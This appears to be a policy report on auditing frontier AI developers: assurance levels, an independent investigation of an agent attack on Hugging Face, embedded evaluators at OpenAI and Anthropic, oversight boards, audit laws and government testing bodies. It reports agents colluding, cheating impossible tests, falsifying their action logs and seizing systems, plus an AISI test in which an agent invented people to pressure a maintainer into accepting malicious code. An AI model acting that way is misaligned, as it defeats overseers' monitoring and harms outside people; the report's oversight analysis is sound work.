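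Evaluators test a model by giving it tasks and studying what it does. On 26 June, METR (2026) published such a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR online access to the model, to a version without the usual guardrails and to the model's reasoning, and OpenAI also answered some written questions. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report.

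About two weeks later, copies of Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and they found each other because of how OpenAI had set up its own computers. A test of Sol alone couldn't have uncovered either problem. An auditor examining the whole company could have asked which other models it was running and what kept them apart.

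Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a company by one part of it. They describe four ways to make it:

- The auditor examines the public model while the company runs a riskier one in-house.
- The company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit, so the results no longer apply.
- Each part is safe separately, but the parts are dangerous together. A model may refuse harmful requests in a chat and still do harm when a program links many small tasks.
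- The public product is secure, but the computers that store the model aren't. A thief could then run the model without any of its safeguards.

Testing models also depends on the developer's goodwill. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the group's evaluations and marks most of the recent ones as partnerships with the developer. METR was able to evaluate the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement because anyone can download them. It can't do that with an unreleased OpenAI or Anthropic model.

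### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which range from a quick test to continuous inspection. The costs in the table are their rough guesses.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | One system, mostly from the outside, and some company documents | Deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
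| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some inner workings of models, samples of logs, records of decisions and past incidents, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, system and decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that also defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including the chips, with surprise inspections by several independent teams | New methods of evasion, and tampering by chip suppliers | Several million dollars a year |

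At AAL-1 the auditor relies mostly on what the company says. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, checks that the model being examined is the one in use, and compares written rules with what staff say happens. These checks are enough to catch carelessness, but a company that sets out to deceive its auditor would probably succeed.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by models among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026.

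According to the paper, the upper two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, were not yet feasible. An auditor at AAL-3 would need a trustworthy account of all the computing a company does to notice an undisclosed training run. That requires records the company can't alter and mathematical proof of how it trained a model, and researchers are still developing both. AAL-4 has to work even against a company determined to cheat, much like the inspections that enforce arms control treaties. The paper suggests that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon, but it calls both dates uncertain.

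The auditors that companies must hire by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord can therefore reach AAL-2 at best, a level that assumes the company is honest. That is a large assumption, given that FirstEnergy employees misled the nuclear regulator about the Davis-Besse plant.

Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluators that would get more work if audits became standard. But the scale puts even the best existing audits, theirs included, on the lowest level.

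### The Hugging Face investigation

On 28 July 2026 METR described what an independent investigation of an incident like the attack on Hugging Face should involve, and a day later OpenAI agreed to admit investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings and explains in detail how far to trust them. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models.

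OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they cooperated and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The agreement left out some questions METR had wanted to ask, such as how the behaviour arose in training and whether it fitted a wider pattern. It also gave the investigators no mandate to judge OpenAI, including the quality of its safeguards and of its plans to fix them.

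The outside investigators examined only one incident, and leaving out the question of a wider pattern was a serious omission. In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The court has yet to test that claim.

The investigators also had little time. The Decoder reports that METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, while OpenAI at first planned for two days. On that visit, OpenAI gave the team about 285 transcripts (records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned), which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents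 that had used the message board.

The team then tested whether its set of transcripts was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Any auditor who receives records from a company could use a check like this, since it doesn't rely on the company's description of what it has handed over.

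OpenAI had already described parts of the incident at a security conference in early August. The investigators added a much fuller account of how the agents organised themselves and why. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together to find a way to cheat the test. They also researched how to falsify the records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small experiments. The falsification may be the most important finding for future auditors, who will depend on such records.

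Wijk and colleagues had to leave a good deal unchecked. They couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board's contents, agents had gained control of the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages, but couldn't rule it out.

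The investigators struggled most with reading the evidence. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so AI agents had to do most of the reading. These agents missed data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts and described one plainly deceptive act much too favourably. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 per cent of the attackers. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to protect other agents, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. A model from a different developer would be safer, though OpenAI might not want to show its transcripts to a rival's system. Running an openly published model on OpenAI's premises could avoid that problem.

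OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a broad description of the investigation's scope and terms. The company allowed only 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. The investigators could tell readers whether anything important was missing, and they said nothing was, except where marked. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

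Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry affected their decisions while drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues warned about this kind of pressure, which METR faced even though it took no fee.

### An earlier look at OpenAI's monitoring

In another project that summer, METR and Redwood each placed a researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to study the system that monitors what the company's agents do. The researchers could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff, but someone accompanied them, and the computers they used stayed in the building.

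METR and Redwood published the results of their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system on 22 October, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several weaknesses that were new to them and to OpenAI, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

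The best evidence so far for placing evaluators inside AI companies comes from OpenAI, where two evaluators needed only three weeks to find faults that could have let an agent misbehave undetected. OpenAI says it fixed them. It received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could also remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to tell readers about any removals.

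### What the companies promised

On 12 September Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. According to Reuters, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

In the negotiations, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October, according to Reuters' sources. They feared that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival, and discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work. The fear is reasonable, but an employee is unlikely to criticise a manager's decision to an evaluator while a colleague is listening. To explain a danger, an evaluator may also need to use information that the company considers a trade secret.

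Anthropic replied that this account didn't describe all of its talks. It said its existing evaluators would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major cuts.

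More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter setting out evaluators' own minimum conditions. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were "critical". But Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner. In December 2025 the two companies announced plans to sell AI services together and to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's model, Claude. If Faculty reported that Claude was dangerous, Accenture would have a harder time selling it to clients.

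Accounting firms have faced the same conflict of interest. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting. After Enron collapsed, Congress stopped accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues would require the same kind of strict separation at AAL-3. Faculty may do honest work, and it probably has more staff than a small non-profit, but Anthropic could have avoided the doubt by choosing a firm with no stake in Claude's sales. When Anthropic announced the choice, it was still working out what Faculty could examine and how Faculty would report.

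### OpenAI's four embedded evaluators

OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company calls them "assessors" and gives each one a different job.

| Evaluator | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would be able to tell | Six staff for four months, with access to agreed models and periods |
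| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run, though METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with no publication of results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study models' inner workings during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

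These are sensible jobs, and the evaluators will see material that outsiders normally don't, including unreleased models and training data. But all four tasks concern how models behave. As Mowshowitz points out, nobody is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An embedded evaluator could do this better than anyone testing a model from outside, and including this check would make the work an audit of the company.

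The rules on talking to staff depart furthest from the pledge. OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a serious conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer worried about a manager would be unlikely to accept that condition. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that none of the evaluators could read Slack, the messaging system where OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

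Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way. This could prevent Apollo from repeating gossip as fact, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence that is hardest to find in documents. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rules on redaction are better than those for the summer's study of the monitoring system. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its report, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI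 safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold data for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the data would look bad. Anyone who hasn't seen the data will find it hard to know which reason applied.

Funding differs too. METR's policy is to refuse payment from developers for such work but accept free use of their models. Goodfire is a company, and Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which is some evidence of its independence. But Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work, and counting it as outside oversight would be misleading when the main readers of its work are OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

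OpenAI defends the arrangement as a beginning, telling NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside evaluators, said they would have "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The company said they could also ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list. It plans a second project with Transluce, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

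Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI decide so much of what its evaluators can examine. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was smaller than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the magazine discloses, but the evaluators' announcements support most of the magazine's criticism. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the pilot's length and purpose, and a six-week visit clearly doesn't put evaluators in the position of employees.

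It is too early for results. Even if Transluce started on the day OpenAI announced the pilots, its six weeks would end in late December 2026, and Apollo's four months would end in March. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If EconoTimes, a small outlet, is right, Apollo may be unable to answer the questions OpenAI gave it. A report that found no sign of sabotage would then be weak evidence about OpenAI's other models.

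### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, while OpenAI was negotiating these contracts, it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak, who says OpenAI told him in a meeting that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that talking to METR was his job.

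Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its secrets, which he denies. All three had publicly criticised the direction of AI development. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. On 8 October they published a letter to several of the company's oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They warned that colleagues were now afraid to speak openly, and asked OpenAI to keep its promise on outside evaluators.

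OpenAI replied the next day in a statement, which Financial Express printed in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach went beyond what the letter described and had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It refused to give details, saying it normally keeps employment matters private.

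Outsiders can't tell who is right. An employee who works with evaluators every day could easily share too much, even with good intentions, and a company has to be able to act on a real leak. But if OpenAI told Korbak no more than he says it did, his former colleagues can't know what they are allowed to share, and it is safest for them to tell evaluators as little as possible. That would harm oversight even if the dismissals were fair.

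The Safety and Security Committee could help by having an independent reviewer examine the evidence and publish a conclusion. OpenAI could also specify in its evaluators' contracts what employees may tell them, and promise not to punish anyone who follows those terms. In November the three researchers said the new terms fell short of Altman's pledge. They have a grievance against the company, but readers can check this claim by comparing the pledge with the contracts.

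### Three oversight boards

An oversight board can question whether a company should build a product at all, which evaluators are rarely hired to do. Google, Axon and Meta have each set up such a board. None of these boards supervised the training of frontier models, but their histories show what happens when outsiders disagree with the company that appointed them.

Google announced an eight-member advisory council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019, with four meetings planned that year. The council could advise Google on questions such as face recognition but had no power to stop anything. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

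Google's council failed over its membership, so it provides no evidence about whether its advice would have been good. Google had chosen the members without consulting its staff or the public, and could abolish the council as easily as it had created it.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had a more serious board. In 2019 its AI ethics board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. The board later spent about a year considering a proposal to let some police forces try drones armed with Tasers, and in May 2022 it voted eight to four against it.

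Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for use in schools. The board had never reviewed that plan, and its members had pleaded with him not to announce it. Nine of the 12 members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project.

The resignations probably did more than the vote to stop the drones, because they drew the attention of journalists and customers, but board members can't use that tactic again once they have left. Axon's earlier agreement on face recognition didn't last. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the ethics board, criticised the trial, but he no longer had a position that would let him delay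 it.

Meta's Oversight Board is the strongest of the three. It has reviewed decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram since 2020. Meta must obey its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta can reject but must respond to publicly. Meta initially paid $130 million into a trust to fund the board and promised another $150 million in 2022. It can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling.

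By the end of 2025, Meta's Oversight Board had made more than 300 policy recommendations, and it said that Meta had carried out, or reported progress on, about three-quarters of them. That is a good record for advice that isn't binding. But "progress" includes work that Meta says it has begun, and a small change of wording counts the same as a major reform.

The board has a legal right to rule against Facebook, but its access to information has been poor at times. In 2021 Facebook told it that a special system for reviewing posts by prominent users affected only a small number of decisions. The Wall Street Journal then used leaked documents to show that the system covered at least 5.8 million people. The board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming, and Facebook admitted that its description had been wrong.

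Meta can also make its biggest decisions without the board. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later, the board said Meta had announced the changes hastily and without following its usual procedure. The board could still rule on individual posts, but under Meta's new rules.

Unlike Meta's board, an AI oversight board would need to rule before a release or a large training run. Meta can restore a wrongly removed post a month later, but a company can't easily take back a model that anyone can download, and it can't undo an attack by its agents. The board would also need its own technical staff to read the evidence in time. Meta's experience suggests that it should have secure funding and binding powers over clearly defined decisions. It should also be able to choose which decisions to review, because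 a company is unlikely to volunteer the most awkward ones.

### Laws that require audits

The Accord and the contracts at OpenAI and Anthropic are voluntary. Illinois's law for the largest developers goes furthest towards making audits compulsory.

The audits start in January 2028, about eighteen months after the governor signed the law. At the rate Gomez and colleagues cite, each developer will release about five major models in that time. The delay gives auditors time to hire staff and agree on standards, but the models they examine will be very different from those legislators had in mind.

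A legal duty means a developer can't stop inviting auditors, which removes some of the pressure METR described. But developers in Illinois will still choose their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

A 2025 California bill, AB 1405, proposed a register of AI auditors. Auditors would have to enrol with a state agency before carrying out any AI audit that state law requires, and members of the public could report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Such a register makes it easier to exclude firms that break the rules, but customers can't use it to identify good auditors unless someone examines the auditors' work, as a public board does for accounting firms.

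California also has less work for frontier AI auditors, because legislators removed an independent audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it in 2025. A California register of auditors could still be useful to Illinois, which will soon need qualified auditors. Where they enrolled should make no difference there.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice comes closer to requiring outside tests. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found no suitable evaluator. The commitment is to test models, so evaluators could fulfil it and still make all four mistakes that Brundage and colleagues describe.

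The FRONTIER Act, which would make independent evaluation part of federal law, had not passed Congress by early December 2026. Its details matter because a weak federal law could replace stronger state laws if Congress chose to override them.

The events of 2026 suggest what such a law should contain. OpenAI's evaluators have needed its permission to enter the building, speak to most employees and publish confidential evidence. The law could give accredited evaluators the right to do all three, with a public body deciding disputes over trade secrets. It could also protect employees who answer evaluators' questions honestly. Without those rights, an audit requirement might only oblige companies to give evaluators the limited access that OpenAI already offers.

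## The record of government experts and public inquiries in AI

Evaluators with a legal right of access would need the backing of a public body that has both AI experts and the power to give orders. No government fully has both. The United Kingdom has the experts but not the power, and the European Union, which has the power, is still building its expertise. In the United States, the government's AI testers have no legal powers, and the officials who do have sometimes acted without the testers.

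The table compares the three bodies in early December 2026.

| | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | US centre, formerly CAISI and now CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Very few, and no permanent head | More than 125, including lawyers and economists |
| Budget | £66 million a year, with an extra £120 million announced in October | $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
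| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers | Can demand access to models covered by the AI Act |
| Power over a model | None | None | Can fine the developer and restrict or withdraw the model |

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 to find out what frontier models can do and to warn ministers about the risks. AISI has priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Its chief technology officer once led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Britain has thus recruited the kind of people that opponents of a public AI agency often argue governments can't recruit.

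Developers voluntarily let AISI test their models. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that it had tested more than 30 models in its first two years (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But AISI isn't a regulator, and Eastern Eye points out that it doesn't approve or ban models. If it finds a danger, it can tell the developer and the government, but the developer decides what to do.

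Developers have acted on some of these findings. Whittaker (2025) notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that OpenAI and Anthropic reported working with the British and American testers on their safeguards. According to OpenAI, the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take over the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes. Anthropic said that one weakness the government teams found led it to restructure its safeguards.

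These are good examples of government testing making AI products safer, although the companies chose which ones to describe. The companies also had their own reasons to act quickly, since few customers would keep using an agent that strangers could take over. None of these findings required a company to give up a profitable release, and if AISI ever recommended that, it would need more than the company's goodwill.

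### The 122 test runs

In July 2026 AISI lost control of one of its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, explains that the institute wanted to compare two simulated computer networks it uses to measure hacking ability. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. The developers had given AISI versions without the usual filters against hacking, and AISI let the models use the open internet to see the most they could do.

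In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the simulation. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concludes that it did so to complete the task.

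Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs, but that rate may not hold elsewhere. AISI had switched off filters that the public version has. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task without breaking the rules, though agents also broke the rules in runs without that mistake. One agent left messages and accounts on the internet that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. AISI also isn't certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

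The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

AISI, an expert government body, made much the same mistake as the companies. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face less than two weeks earlier, also during a test of hacking ability. Government experts aren't under pressure to sell a product, but that doesn't help them foresee what a new model will do. AISI does compare well on openness. It published its errors within weeks, much faster than Anthropic disclosed its earliest break-in, and plans to have METR review the incident.

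AISI made most of the changes that followed. It is restricting internet access in its hacking tests, building monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It is also looking through past tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed. Anthropic and OpenAI are helping with the investigation, but the report mentions no changes to either company's models or tests. AISI had found a problem with two of the world's most capable models but had no authority to require the companies to make changes.

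### Dependence on American models

AISI's access also depends on the United States, where most of the developers are. In September 2026, news reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the American government had reviewed them. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes a letter from that month in which AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

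On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* treats this as the end of an American block. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, so the extent of the block is unclear. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is.

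More money would not solve this problem. On 24 October the government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is almost two years' funding at the present rate and can pay for better tests, but Britain can't make an American company hand over a model it doesn't sell there. A law could make testing a condition of selling in Britain, if the government were willing to see companies leave the market.

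### What Britain can do with a warning

The British government has been slow to give itself such powers. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the country still had no comprehensive AI law in September 2026, and that the government had rejected an emergency power to switch off an AI model. In October Narayan said the government would legislate "wherever necessary". It planned to amend a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses.

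In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, criticises the plans for containing "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also warns that the duty to report incidents might apply only to victims, such as operators of essential services, and not to the companies whose models caused the incidents. A hospital may be able to report a break-in to its computers, but it probably can't tell which model caused it or why it happened.

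The October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). AISI mostly studies what models might do, so a unit investigating actual incidents would fill a gap, though it will still need records from the developers.

AISI has more influence over ministers than over companies. In a November letter, it told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence that they would work on much more capable systems. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute also believed that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it was "highly uncertain". Burnham read that conclusion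 to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He then set up a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, and promised to seek an international agreement in 2027 that would include checks by independent experts.

For now, though, he could only ask the companies to be open and to work with AISI. On the day he spoke, Anthropic announced that it would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to make it safer. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports both events but doesn't suggest that the letter caused the delay.

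The letter also shows how close AISI is to the politicians it advises. AISI is part of a government department, and its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser, which probably helped its warning reach him. But according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, AISI published the letter because Burnham asked it to, and another prime minister might have kept it private. The government already doesn't disclose some of AISI's work. When a member of Parliament asked which companies had let AISI test their latest models before release, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government doesn't give a running commentary on testing.

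### The American centre

The American centre has the same basic job as AISI but much less money and far less stable leadership. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 had renamed it again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

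Although small, the centre has done useful work. Besides finding the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, it published a detailed comparison in September 2025 of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. When the testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. In *CAISI Letter*, the Republican senator Budd (2026) cites this evaluation and asks the administration for more research of the same quality.

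The administration could easily welcome the DeepSeek report because it made American companies look better than their Chinese rivals. The findings may still be right, and anyone can check them by downloading DeepSeek's models and repeating the tests. A report that made a large American company look bad would be a much better test of the centre's independence, but the public may not get to see one.

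In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, among those who gave the instruction. The pause was supposed to last while the government implemented the June executive order, but the centre had not resumed publishing by November. The White House had also made the centre remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

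The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign from the post within days of his appointment. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office during Trump's first term. NDTV reported that Fall resigned after three months and that the administration had left the centre out of some of its biggest decisions on AI. The head of the centre's parent institute has also been its acting director since then.

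Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that Congress has never written the centre's responsibilities into law, so even a budget as large as AISI's might not give it enough authority. An administration can change what the centre does, or stop consulting it, without asking Congress.

### A confidential review before release

Accounts differ on who is in charge of the secret tests for the voluntary review that the June order created. Tom's Hardware named the standards institute and two security agencies, the National Security Agency and CISA. The Brennan Center, a legal research and campaign group, names the Treasury instead of the standards institute. CNA says that CAISI has a role in the testing, while the Wall Street Journal reports that a national security memo from the same period leaves CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

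Security agencies know more than a standards institute about how foreign hackers work, and they can use classified information about particular targets. But the order has given new work to CISA, which the Brennan Center warns is already badly weakened, having lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

Tucker (2026) reports in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the new process was in use by August, with many of its details still confidential. Keeping the tests secret stops developers from tuning their models to pass them, and publishing what a model can do might help criminals choose a tool. These reasons for secrecy apply less strongly to a list of which models the agencies reviewed, how long each review took and whether the developer changed anything afterwards. Without that information, nobody outside the government can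 tell whether the review is finding dangers or approving everything.

The review may also be less voluntary than it appears in the order. AI analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might change their release plans if they feared security officials would call a model risky. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI in June to limit the release of its next model, and OpenAI did so for a few weeks. A company that has government contracts or fears new regulation may find such a request hard to refuse.

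### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department, citing risks to national security, sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls. The order made the company suspend access to its newest models in June.

Export controls normally stop companies from sending sensitive technology, such as advanced chips, to particular countries or buyers. The law lets the department tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, without first proposing a rule and inviting comments. It also exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review. The department can therefore act very quickly, and a company has few ways to challenge its decision. One member of the House of Lords said Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act.

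Part of the concern about Anthropic came from another company. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon raised safety issues about Anthropic with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who has no direct responsibility for testing AI. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models, so it may well have known something important, but it also develops its own models. A public expert body could have checked the warning and published its reasons, but the centre that should have done this had just lost the right to publish.

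Outsiders don't know exactly what danger the officials saw, or what Anthropic changed before the government lifted the controls a few weeks later. The models may have been dangerous and Anthropic may have fixed them, or the officials may have overreacted and then backed down. A political motive is also possible, given the administration's long quarrel with the company.

Still, the episode shows that the American government can stop a frontier model. The government acted faster than any regulator in the earlier case histories, and before anyone had reported a disaster. It had plenty of authority but no public process for deciding when to use it.

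### Reporting to the White House

In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISSI to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that a White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

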